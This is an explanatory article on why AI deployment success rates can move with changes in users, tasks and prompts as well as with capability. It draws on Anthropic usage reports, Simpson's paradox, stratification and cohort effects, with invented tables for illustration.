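# Separating capability change from shifts in users and tasks in AI deployment success rates

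## What a deployment success rate measures and why it can move

The deployment success rate of an AI system is the share of sessions in a given period that a scorer marks as having done what the user wanted. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or running code. Providers can track the rate from week to week, but it can change because the users or their tasks change, even when the system's capability stays the same.

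Readers can easily mistake a change in the success rate for a change in the system's capability. The rate is an average over whichever people used the system, the tasks they brought and how they phrased them, so it can rise when the system hasn't changed or stay flat when the system has improved.

### How a provider gets the number

Conversations from live use have no reference answers. The provider can't have staff read millions of private conversations, so a language model reads the transcripts and judges each one. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, this method goes back to *Clio* (2024), a paper on a system in which Claude models process real conversations in several stages and analysts see aggregated results.

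The most detailed public example is *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026). It uses one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, and one million records from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each transcript, including whether it had completed the task successfully. The answer was yes for 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records.

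The researchers tested candidate prompts for the judging model against a human's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai transcripts, whose users had sent feedback and given permission to view them. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data instead. A simple question about success agreed with the human ratings better than an elaborate one did. The researchers claim only "directional accuracy", so the ordering of two rates is more trustworthy than the level of either. This limitation matters less for a time series, because a constant bias cancels when one period's rate is subtracted from another's, provided the judging model also stays the same.

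With a million independent conversations and a success rate of 67%, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. A one-point change is therefore almost never due to sampling noise, but the small standard error does not help identify the cause.

Coding sessions leave better evidence of success than chats do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026, and measures success in two ways. For judged success, a model reads the full transcript and chooses one of four verdicts: succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, or no clear goal. Verified success also requires at least one concrete sign that the work succeeded, such as passing tests, a saved or submitted code change that matches the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The success rate for the same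 sessions depends heavily on which standard is applied. Among users whom a classifier rated intermediate or better at their task, 28–33% of sessions reached verified success and 91–92% reached at least partial success.

Even the strict measure covers only what appears in the transcript, since Anthropic does not observe whether anyone went on to use the code. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher verified success rate than software engineers, and the researchers suspect this is partly because managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

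Data collection also keeps changing. Up to March 2026, each Economic Index report drew on a sample of about a week. The June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) describes a switch to continuous daily sampling, which revealed a weekly pattern. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat conversations (including Cowork, another Anthropic product) on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If personal and work requests succeed at different rates, a daily success rate would also vary over the week.

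### Why 67% and 49% do not rank two systems

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the predominant model in the sample, according to Anthropic's summary of the January findings, so both headline figures mostly describe the same model. Without knowing this, a reader might conclude from the lower API figure that the API works less well than the chat product.

The first difference is what the judge scores. On Claude.ai it scores a whole conversation, while on the API it scores a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, because API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. A chat user whose first answer falls short can complain, get a better one and end with a success. The same exchange through the API would leave several records, some of them failures. The 49% is therefore a rate over prompt-response pairs, not sessions.

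The tasks differ as well. Computer and mathematical work made up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample, while educational work made up 4% and 16%, respectively. Which sample has the harder tasks depends on how difficulty is measured. Anthropic's summary describes the API tasks as typically more challenging, but by Claude's estimates a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task.

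Success rates on the API and Claude.ai also differ for tasks of equal length. On the API, Appel and colleagues found that success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, with the fitted line crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined more slowly, and the fitted line would reach 50% at about 19 hours, though that point is well beyond most of the data. This roughly fivefold difference in task length doesn't mean the model is five times as capable on Claude.ai. The researchers suggest that conversation breaks a long task into short steps, with a chance to correct course at each one. They also note that users choose which tasks to bring to each platform, and that these choices differ between the two.

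### The rate as a weighted average

The way to keep these influences apart is to sort sessions into strata, groups alike in task, difficulty or user. Let $w_k$ be the share of all sessions that fall in stratum $k$, and $r_k$ the success rate within it. The overall rate is then

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k ,$$

with the shares summing to one. Appel and colleagues give figures for two clusters of Claude.ai requests, which is enough to fill in a small version. The last row follows by subtraction from the overall 67%.

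| Stratum | Share of sessions | Success rate | Contribution to R (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 14.8% | 61% | 9.0 |
| Personal life management | 2.6% | 78% | 2.1 |
| Everything else | 82.6% | 67.7% | 55.9 |

Suppose software's share falls by ten points and personal life management's share rises by ten, while the system and the success rate in each category stay the same. R still rises by 0.10 × (78 − 61) = 1.7 points, to 68.7%, which is a change of more than thirty standard errors.

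R can move because of changes in the system, the tasks, the prompts or the users. A change in the system, such as a new model or a better tool, affects the success rates $r_k$. A change in the tasks mainly affects the shares $w_k$, but it also affects the $r_k$ if the work within a stratum gets harder or easier. Prompts affect the $r_k$, since a task that fails with a vague prompt may succeed with a clear one. Users affect both the $w_k$ and the $r_k$, because they choose the tasks, write the prompts and decide when to keep trying and when to give up. The user base can change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February of that year.

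### What counts as a capability change

A capability change is a change in the probability that the system succeeds on the same task, given the same user input. In symbols, let $p_t(x,u)$ be the probability that the system, as it stands at time $t$, succeeds on task $x$ when the user supplies input $u$. Between an earlier time 0 and a later time 1, the capability change on that task is

$$p_1(x,u) - p_0(x,u),$$

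with $x$ and $u$ identical on both sides. It is a quantity per task and input, so a system can gain on some tasks and lose on others.

A stratum's success rate $r_k$ can change even when the system is frozen, because it is the average of $p_t(x,u)$ over whatever tasks and inputs landed in that stratum during the period. Appel and colleagues give the example of debugging, a label that covers both a small fix to one function and the reworking of an entire codebase. A rise in the success rate for "debugging" might mean a better system or smaller bugs. Finer strata help, but the privacy rules behind these data limit how fine they can be. Any cell with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts is suppressed, and the thresholds for request clusters are higher.

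In the definition, "system" covers everything the provider puts between the user's words and the result, including the model, its tools and any memory stored from earlier sessions. "The same user input" has to mean the same opening request and the same way of responding as the work unfolds, because the wording of later messages in a long conversation depends on the system's earlier answers.

### Why anyone watches the series

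A test before release describes a system only at that time. If the system's success rate in live use later rises, one explanation is that it has become more capable since its last formal assessment, in which case the assessment is out of date and needs repeating. Live use also produces data without extra testing, in volumes no test team could match. Anthropic argues more generally for monitoring after release, because what happens in use emerges from the model, the user and the product together, and tests before release can't fully characterise it.

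The same work contains such a success series. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each had succeeded; the doubling is for the top level. Looking only at that level removes the effect of shifts between easier and harder levels. But the staff had four more months of practice by the end, and the tasks within the top level may have changed. Some of the doubling very plausibly reflects greater capability, but we can't tell how much from this series alone.

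Model release dates can help separate capability change from other causes. Anthropic tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if model capability alone were responsible, the duration would jump with each new model. Because it rose smoothly instead, Anthropic suggested that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks, and a product that "improves daily" may also have contributed.

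This test doesn't work for a learning deployment, meaning a deployed system that changes in use through stored memory or continued training. Such a system can improve without a release date, and gradual improvement would produce a smooth curve, as would a gradual change in who uses it. Because no announcement marks when the last assessment has gone out of date, the success series is both more valuable and harder to interpret. Memory also builds up user by user, at the same pace as the user's own practice, so the two tend to rise together. It can also change how people behave. Persistent memory was among the features added to Claude between the August and November samples, and Appel and colleagues suggest that such features may have moved users towards more collaborative ways of working. If so, a single product change would have altered both the system and its inputs.

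### The two errors

Someone who treats a rise in R as a sign of capability change, and a flat R as a sign of none, can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, in which the mix gets easier, R rises, and the provider retests a system that has not changed. The shift from software to personal requests worked out above, which raised R from 67% to 68.7%, is a small example. False alarms waste testers' time, and after a few of them people stop paying attention to rises in R.

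Usage and models commonly change at the same time. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March Economic Index report, found that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and the average request became slightly simpler by most measures. Over the same three months, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6. Any rise in the success rate between the two samples could therefore have come from the new models, the change in usage, or both.

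The other error is to miss a real improvement because a harder mix of requests hides it. If the software requests returned when the rate was at the example's 68.7%, the mix would go back to November's and lower the rate by 1.7 points. If the system also gained 1.7 points in every stratum, the overall rate would stay at 68.7%, and a more capable system would remain in use under an outdated assessment. With a somewhat larger shift in the mix, the overall rate would fall even though the rate in every stratum rose, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

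How much weight each error deserves depends on what the system could do with the extra ability, which is a matter for the decision rule. But missed gains may not be rare. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not have a higher success rate in their data, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks.

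## How a changing task mix can raise, lower or reverse the overall rate

A system can get better at every kind of task while its overall success rate falls. The numbers below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real data. Suppose a provider sorts sessions into routine and hard ones, and counts 10,000 sessions in each of two months.

| Stratum | Month 1 sessions | Month 1 successes | Month 1 rate | Month 2 sessions | Month 2 successes | Month 2 rate |
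|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 93% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 5,000 | 2,400 | 48% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 10,000 | 7,050 | 70.5% |

Success rose by 3 points on routine sessions and by 8 points on hard ones, yet the overall rate fell by 9.5 points because routine sessions had four times the weight of hard ones in month 1 and equal weight in month 2. A provider who watched only the overall rate in the bottom row would conclude that the system had got worse and see no reason to retest it, even though the success rate on hard sessions had just risen by a fifth. The section on standardising splits the 9.5-point fall into parts.

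A much smaller shift would also have hidden both improvements. At the month 2 rates, the overall rate falls below 80% once routine sessions make up less than about 71% of the total, which would have taken a drop of only nine points in their share instead of thirty.

In the opposite case, also invented, the system stays the same, succeeding on 90% of routine sessions and 40% of hard ones, while the routine share grows from 50% to 80%. The overall rate rises from 65% to 80%. It would have risen by the same amount if the mix had stayed the same and the system's success rate on hard sessions had gone from 40% to 70%, so a chart of the overall rate can't distinguish the two.

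### How large a mix effect can be

The mix effect is the part of a change in the overall rate that comes from changes in the strata's shares. It has an upper limit, which a provider can calculate from the shares and the stratum rates.

Hold each stratum's success rate fixed at $r_k$, and let $\Delta w_k$ be the change in its share of sessions. The mix effect is then

$$M = \sum_k \Delta w_k \, r_k .$$

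The shares sum to one in both periods, so any share that some strata gain, others must lose. The total share that moves is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\Delta w_k| .$$

The half is there because the sum counts each moved point twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The overall rate rises most when all of the moving share leaves the stratum with the lowest rate and arrives in the one with the highest. In that case each moved unit of share adds $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$. The overall rate falls most when the same share moves the other way. So

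$$|M| \le D \,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

With only two strata, any share that one loses goes to the other, so the mix effect equals the limit. For the unchanged system, 30 points of share moved between strata whose success rates differ by 50 points, which accounts for the whole 15-point rise (0.30 × 50). If the stratum rates have also changed, the limit still holds for the mix effect, provided the calculation uses one period's rates throughout.

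The 50-point gap in the invented example is large. In Appel and colleagues' data, the success rates for software and personal life management requests are 61% and 78%, a gap of 17 points. The two kinds of request also differ in other ways. Claude estimated that a competent professional would need 3.3 hours for the average software request and 1.8 hours for the average personal one. It also judged that users could have done the work without help for 82% of software requests and 96% of personal ones. If 30 points of share moved between two strata 17 points apart, the overall rate would change by 5.1 points, about a third of the effect in the invented example.

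The limit is most useful for ruling out a shift in task mix as the full explanation for a change in the overall rate. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. If those tasks are one stratum and all other tasks are another, and their success rates also differ by 17 points, the shift could have changed the overall rate by at most 1.0 point. If the overall rate had risen by five points over those months, at least four would have to come from changes in success rates within the two strata.

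Those four points might still not be capability change, because the limit covers only shifts that the labels record, and a broad label can hide a larger shift within it. In month 1 of the first example, suppose the routine stratum is half quick questions, where the system succeeds 98% of the time, and half small edits, where it succeeds 82% of the time, which gives the 90% in the table. If quick questions then grow to three quarters of routine sessions while the system stays the same, the routine rate rises to 94% and the overall rate rises from 80% to 83.2%. The split between routine and hard sessions hasn't changed, so the limit based on those labels is zero, and the provider would attribute all 3.2 points to better performance within the strata.

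With three strata (quick questions, small edits and hard sessions), the recorded shift in share would be 20 points, and the gap between the best and worst strata would be 58 points. The limit would then be 11.6 points, well above the 3.2 that the shift produced. Splitting strata never lowers the limit. Finer labels can reveal movement that coarser ones missed, and because a coarse stratum's rate is an average of the finer rates inside it, splitting can only widen the gap between the best and worst strata or leave it unchanged.

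The choice of label matters for the same reason. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks by the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt, Claude.ai's success rate was 70% on tasks below high-school level and 66% on college-level ones. Strata based on schooling alone would therefore differ by only about four points, and under the limit, the mix would seem to matter little. But the same conversations include clusters whose success rates differ by 17 points. A small gap between strata may just mean that the labels separate easy work from hard work poorly.

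### Simpson's paradox

The two-month example, where both strata improve and the total falls, is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, gave a milder version, in which an association that holds in both groups disappears when they are pooled. In his medical example, 8 of 13 treated men survive (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%). When the sexes are pooled, the survival rate is 50% both with treatment (20 of 40) and without it (6 of 12). The advantage disappears because women, who survive less often with or without treatment, make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

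The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets out two conditions for such a reversal. First, the groups' shares must differ between the two sides of the comparison. If the task mix is identical in both months and every group improves, the overall rate must improve too. Second, the ranges of the groups' success rates must overlap. An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so the total in the two-month example could not have fallen if every rate in month 2 had been above 90%, the best rate of month 1, but hard sessions were at 48%. Success rates on easy and hard work usually differ by far more than a system improves between two periods, so a provider can seldom rule out a reversal from the rates alone and will have to look at the shares.

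In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009), cited in the encyclopedia, random tables produced a reversal less than 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low for deployed AI systems, whose tables aren't random. If people bring harder tasks because the system has improved, which a later section examines, the improvement will coincide with a shift in tasks that hides it.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a DePaul University teaching page, reports that the campus as a whole admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania page for students, breaks down admissions for the six largest departments.

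| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that were harder for both sexes to get into. A follow-up page from the University of Pennsylvania recomputes the overall admission rates using the same department weights for each sex. The 15-point advantage for men then becomes a 4-point advantage for women (43% against 39%).

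This is not a full Simpson's reversal, because the encyclopedia's strict definition requires the difference to go the same way in every group, and men had the higher rate in departments C and E. In a deployment series, too, a mix effect can reverse the sign of the overall change when most strata move one way and a few move the other. Real data will usually have this mixed pattern.

### When to stratify

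Simpson noticed that you can't tell from the arithmetic alone which figure to believe. Before giving the medical example, he used the same numbers to describe a pack of 52 cards that a baby had been playing with. An investigator asks whether red cards are more often plain (not a king, queen or knave) than black ones, and separates the dirty cards from the clean ones in case dirt matters. Red cards are slightly more often plain in both groups, but the association disappears in the whole pack, as anyone who knows a pack of cards would expect. Simpson trusted the combined table for the cards but the separate tables for the medical example, because a treatment that helps both men and women can hardly be useless to people in general.

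Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains that the answers differ because they depend on how the stratifying variable is causally related to the comparison and the outcome. Sex is a common cause because it can influence both who takes the treatment and who recovers, so comparing patients of the same sex removes its distorting influence. In the card example, the baby preferred red cards and court cards, so both features made a card more likely to get dirty. Dirt is therefore a common effect, and sorting by it creates an association between the two features that the pack does not have.

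A variable can also lie on the path between the cause and the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of birth control pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots. Comparing only women who are pregnant, or only women who aren't, leaves out the pill's effect through preventing pregnancy. An estimate of the pill's total effect on clotting should therefore pool the two groups.

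Under Pearl's rule for a single stratifying variable, the separate figures for each group give the effect if two conditions hold. The thing being compared must not affect the variable, and the variable must block every path between that thing and the outcome that begins with an arrow into that thing. A variable on the causal path from the thing being compared to the outcome fails the first condition. Pearl also proves that an action that raises the chance of success in every group must raise it overall, provided the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. A better system can violate that condition by changing what people ask it to do.

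A deployment series compares a system's success rate in month 1 with its rate in month 2, and the tasks can be stratified by difficulty. If a university term begins in the same week as an update, the calendar determines both which version people use and which tasks they bring, so it makes sense to compare the versions within strata. But if users bring harder tasks because the update made the system better, the update affects success partly by changing task difficulty, and the pooled and stratified rates measure different things. The pooled rate measures how often users succeed after the update, including on any tasks it encouraged them to try. Comparing within strata comes closer to measuring whether the system has become more likely to succeed on the same task.

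A provider deciding whether to retest is interested in capability, so it should stratify by difficulty in both cases. This excludes the update's effect on users' choices, which is part of the total effect but not of capability.

The admissions data have a similar structure. If men and women tend to choose different departments, then department lies on the path from an applicant's sex to the decision. The pooled gap correctly describes the difference in men's and women's admission rates. But the accusation was that the people deciding on applications favoured men, so the relevant comparison is within departments. On a UCLA lecture slide, Pearl uses this case to ask why one should break the figures down by department rather than by some other variable. Answering that requires knowing who makes the decisions, because the table would look the same whoever made them.

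When task difficulty depends on who the users are, comparing success rates only among equally difficult tasks can mistake a change in users for a change in capability. Skilled users may bring harder tasks and also write better prompts. If more of them arrive after an update, the success rate on hard tasks can rise even though the system is no more capable.

A provider should also avoid strata based on what happens after the system starts to respond, such as session length. The next example, also invented, uses the same 10,000 tasks before and after an update and sorts them by whether the session turned out short or long.

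| Stratum | Sessions before | Rate before | Sessions after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,000 | 90% | 7,000 | 88.6% |
| Long | 5,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 70% | 10,000 | 71% |

The update affected only 2,000 tasks that used to take long sessions. The system now finishes them quickly, and its success rate on them rises from 80% to 85%. These tasks were the easier part of the long stratum, so moving them out lowers that stratum's rate. They are also slightly harder than the average short session, so adding them to the short stratum lowers its rate too. Both rates fall even though the system didn't get worse at any task, so the pooled rate is the one to trust here. Stratifying by the user's opening request avoids this problem, because the request is made before the system does anything.

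Adding more variables isn't a safe substitute for thinking about causes. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. In principle, adding another variable can reverse any association. Different causal explanations can also produce identical tables, so the provider may not be able to tell from session logs alone which explanation is right. It needs outside evidence about why the mix changed, such as a marketing campaign, a price change or the dates of the school holidays.

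### A reversal between countries and US states

Appel and colleagues found a different kind of reversal in Claude's usage data. Claude succeeded less often in countries where users' prompts required more years of schooling to understand, but across US states the relationship was the opposite.

The relationship across states is weaker, and it lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for income per head, purpose of use, task length, how much autonomy users gave Claude and several other variables. The safest reading is that success falls as prompt education rises across countries, and that no clear relationship exists across states. The researchers suggest that educated populations may attempt harder tasks, which would lower success across countries, and that education may make no difference to success where conditions are more alike.

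Even if the state result were solid, this would not be a strict Simpson's paradox, in which the association across a whole dataset reverses within the groups that make it up. The country comparison has one point per country, and the state comparison divides only the United States. A strict reversal would require pooling regions from all the countries and finding that success falls with prompt education across the pool but rises across the regions within each country. Nobody has shown that here. The two results disagree about how average success relates to average prompt education at two levels of aggregation, country and state.

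Neither level describes individual sessions. A country's average prompt could be sophisticated because the country has many programmers, while most of its failures come from other users. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds for the individuals in those groups.

A provider predicting how a shift in its user base will change the success rate can reach different answers from country and state data. Suppose usage grows fastest in US states with more sophisticated prompts. Based on the pattern across countries, the provider would expect the overall rate to fall, so it might take a steady rate as a sign that capability had improved. Based on the raw pattern across states, it would expect the rate to rise, so the same steady rate would look like a decline in capability. With the controls included, the state data give no firm reason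 to expect a change in either direction.

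## Changes in who uses the system and how they prompt it

What people use an AI system for can change noticeably in three months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, use of Claude.ai shifted from coursework to personal use by about 7 percentage points of all conversations. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to new, more casual users.

According to Anthropic, coursework's share fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points in countries where term was under way. If the two groups of countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the break accounts for about 7 of the 12 points, and coursework's share should recover by that much when term starts. New users may explain some of the remaining fall. Sign-ups increased from around February, and Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts brought in many first-time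 users during the sampling period. Personal matters make up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who signed up a year earlier.

A task's share of usage can fall even as people do more of it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that work messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share still fell from 47% to 27%, because other messages grew eightfold. The researchers attribute most of that fall to changing habits within cohorts of users who joined at around the same time, rather than to new users with different habits. So a provider can't hold the task mix steady just by limiting the data to existing accounts.

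In the ChatGPT data, requests for information or advice grew faster than requests for a finished piece of work. Answers to the requests for advice also scored higher, both with a classifier that estimates user satisfaction and in direct feedback from users. This shift would tend to raise the average rating even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

### Work that moves between products

Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code now produces much of the traffic. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, in relative terms.

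Such a move can raise the success rate of both products at once. In the November data, software requests on Claude.ai succeeded 61% of the time, below the Claude.ai average of 67% but above the API average of 49%. If those requests kept their 61% success rate after moving, Claude.ai would lose some below-average sessions and the API would gain some above-average ones. The rate would probably change, because Claude Code splits work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. But a provider that tracks each product separately should still check whether work has moved between them before crediting either one with an improvement.

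The mix of tasks also changes within a single product. Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Treating all Claude Code sessions as one stratum would hide these shifts.

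### Weekends, school terms and tax deadlines

In Anthropic's June 2026 report, personal use rose by nearly 15 percentage points on weekends, a shift that can change the success rate even when the system stays the same. In the November data, the success rate for personal life management was 17 points higher than for software. If the same gap separated personal requests from all others, the overall success rate would be about 2.5 points higher on a Saturday than on a Friday.

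Averaging over whole weeks removes this cycle. Anthropic's November and February samples both began on a Thursday and covered the same number of days, so weekends can't explain the rise in personal use between them.

Using whole weeks doesn't remove seasonal changes, such as the winter break. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. Comparing a week with the same week a year earlier would account for academic terms and deadlines, but the system will usually have changed a lot in a year. Last year's data are more useful for showing how much the task mix normally changes at that time of year.

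The mix of tasks also changes over the week within broad categories such as coding and work, and the category labels hide this. Claude Code sessions at weekends include less backend architecture and API debugging, and more AI agent design, quantitative trading and games. Work requests on nights and weekends are more often associated with better-paid occupations. Analysts should therefore compare weekdays with weekdays, even in a time series limited to coding or to work.

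### Experienced users succeed more often

Success rates differ by tenure, the time since a user signed up. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded in 73.1% of their conversations, compared with 66.7% for everyone else, according to figures that the trade site PPC Land took from Anthropic's report. Anthropic's summary describes this difference of 6.4 percentage points as a "10% higher success rate", which is correct as a ratio but easy to misread as ten percentage points.

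With that gap, if the share of conversations from high-tenure users fell by ten points, the overall rate would fall by about 0.6 points. That drop is small compared with the weekend effect, but it lasts longer because a large group of new users can take months to become high-tenure users.

High-tenure users may of course bring different tasks. To check, Anthropic ran three regressions, which have the general form

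$$y_i = \alpha + \beta H_i + \gamma_{k(i)} + \delta^\top Z_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded and 0 if not, and $H_i$ is 1 if the user has high tenure. The term $\gamma_{k(i)}$ gives each kind of task its own baseline success rate, so the regression compares high- and low-tenure users only within the same kind of task. $Z_i$ stands for the model, the use case (work, personal or coursework) and the country. $\beta$ is the quantity of interest, the extra success associated with high tenure.

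| What the regression holds constant | Extra success for high-tenure users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| Task | about 3 points |
| Task, model, use case and country | about 4 points |

The task categories combine O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, with Anthropic's own clusters of similar requests. One cluster covers financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. The result doesn't depend much on the six-month cutoff, since Anthropic got similar estimates with other definitions of high tenure.

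Holding the task constant lowers the estimate from 5 points to 3, which is a little surprising because Anthropic describes experienced users' tasks as more challenging, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts rises by almost a year for each year since sign-up. If their tasks were harder for Claude, the estimate should have risen. Since it fell, experienced users must on balance choose kinds of task that Claude does well.

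The tenure figures also give a rough idea of how success changed after November, which the report's table of changes between the two samples omits. The average success rate in February must lie between 66.7% and 73.1%, and would be 68.8% if high-tenure users had a third of the conversations. November's rate was 67%, so the overall rate can have fallen only slightly, if at all, and may well have risen. The shift of 7 points of share from coursework to personal use could account for up to 1.2 points of a rise, if the success rates for those two uses differ by no more than 17 points. The new Claude models could account for the rest of the rise, or for all of it.

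### Early adopters, practice and users who leave

One explanation Anthropic offers for the remaining 3 or 4 points is that people learn with practice how to get what they want from Claude. Some differences in behaviour fit this explanation. Experienced users are 8.7 points less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, and 3.6 points more likely to refine a result over several turns. But Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, and that the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

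These explanations imply different trends in the success rate of a system that doesn't change. If practice is responsible, the rate will rise as users gain experience. If early adopters were more skilled, it will fall as less technical people join. If unsuccessful users leave, it will rise as they go, and a price increase could speed this up by driving out the least satisfied users first.

If less successful users leave, the success rate can rise by as much as the gap Anthropic found, even if no one learns anything. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and use the system equally often. Half of them succeed in 80% of their sessions and half in 50%, so the group's success rate is 65%. Six months later, each person's rate is the same, but 450 of the more successful half are still active and only 200 of the other half. The remaining users' success rate is (450 × 80% + 200 × 50%) / 650, or 70.8%, which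 is 5.8 points higher. Controlling for the task wouldn't remove this gap if both halves bring the same tasks.

Researchers have found this pattern in other online behaviour. In *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues studied posts on Reddit, a discussion site, from 2007 to 2014. Users were about as active at the start as they would ever be, but the average number of posts per month rose with time on the site because less active users left. The same thing can happen within minutes. In an example from *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017), people speed up as they read a social feed when sessions of equal length are compared. When all sessions are pooled, the average time per item rises instead, because the fastest readers finish first and drop out of the average.

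Barbosa and colleagues found the cause by splitting each cohort according to how long its members eventually stayed. A provider can do the same with success rates. If people who are still active after six months already did better in their first month than those who left, at least part of the tenure gap exists because less successful users left.

### A wave of newcomers

New users can lower the overall success rate even while every existing cohort improves. In the following invented example, an advertising campaign brings in 10,000 extra sessions in month 2.

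| Signed up | Month 1 sessions | Month 1 rate | Month 2 sessions | Month 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 1 | 8,000 | 74% | 8,000 | 75% |
| In month 1 | 2,000 | 64% | 2,000 | 66% |
| In month 2 | none | – | 10,000 | 65% |
| All | 10,000 | 72% | 20,000 | 69.1% |

Both cohorts present in month 1 succeed more often in month 2, and month 2's new users succeed more often than month 1's new users did. The overall success rate still falls by 2.9 points, because the share of sessions from first-month users grows from a fifth to half. Without the campaign's users, the overall rate would have risen from 72% to 73.2%.

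When the same sessions are sorted by tenure, the success rate of users past their first month falls from 74% in month 1 to 73.2% in month 2. Experienced users seem to have got slightly worse, but the rate fell because the month 2 group also includes people who signed up in month 1, who succeed less often. Both cohorts in the group improved. A provider that uses tenure strata should therefore look at sign-up cohorts as well.

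Reddit had the same pattern for years. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average comment got shorter over time, even though comments within every yearly cohort of users got longer after an abrupt initial drop. The average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments.

### Why tenure, cohort and date can't all be separated

A single regression can't separate the effects of tenure, sign-up date and calendar date, because any two of them determine the third. Someone with twelve months' tenure in February 2026 must have signed up in February 2025.

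Write $t$ for the calendar month, $c$ for the sign-up month and $a$ for tenure in months, so that $t = c + a$. Suppose each affects the success rate in a straight line:

$$R = \mu + \tau t + \kappa c + \lambda a .$$

In this equation, $\tau$ is the monthly gain from a better system, $\kappa$ is how much better each month's sign-ups are than the previous month's, and $\lambda$ is the monthly gain from practice. Adding any number $d$ to both $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ and subtracting it from $\tau$ changes the predicted rate by $d(c + a - t)$, which is always zero. Every choice of $d$ therefore fits the data equally well, and collecting more sessions doesn't help.

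For example, suppose all user cohorts have the same success rate in any given month, and that rate rises by one percentage point a month. The system may be improving by a point a month while its users learn nothing. Or the system may be unchanged while users gain a point a month from practice, and each new cohort starts a point ahead of the last because its members have practised on other chatbots. Both explanations predict these same success rates.

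What the data do contain is sums and differences of the effects:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One cohort at two dates | $\tau + \lambda$, a better system plus practice |
| Newcomers at two dates | $\tau + \kappa$, a better system plus better newcomers |
| Old and new users on the same date | $\lambda - \kappa$, practice minus the advantage of later cohorts |

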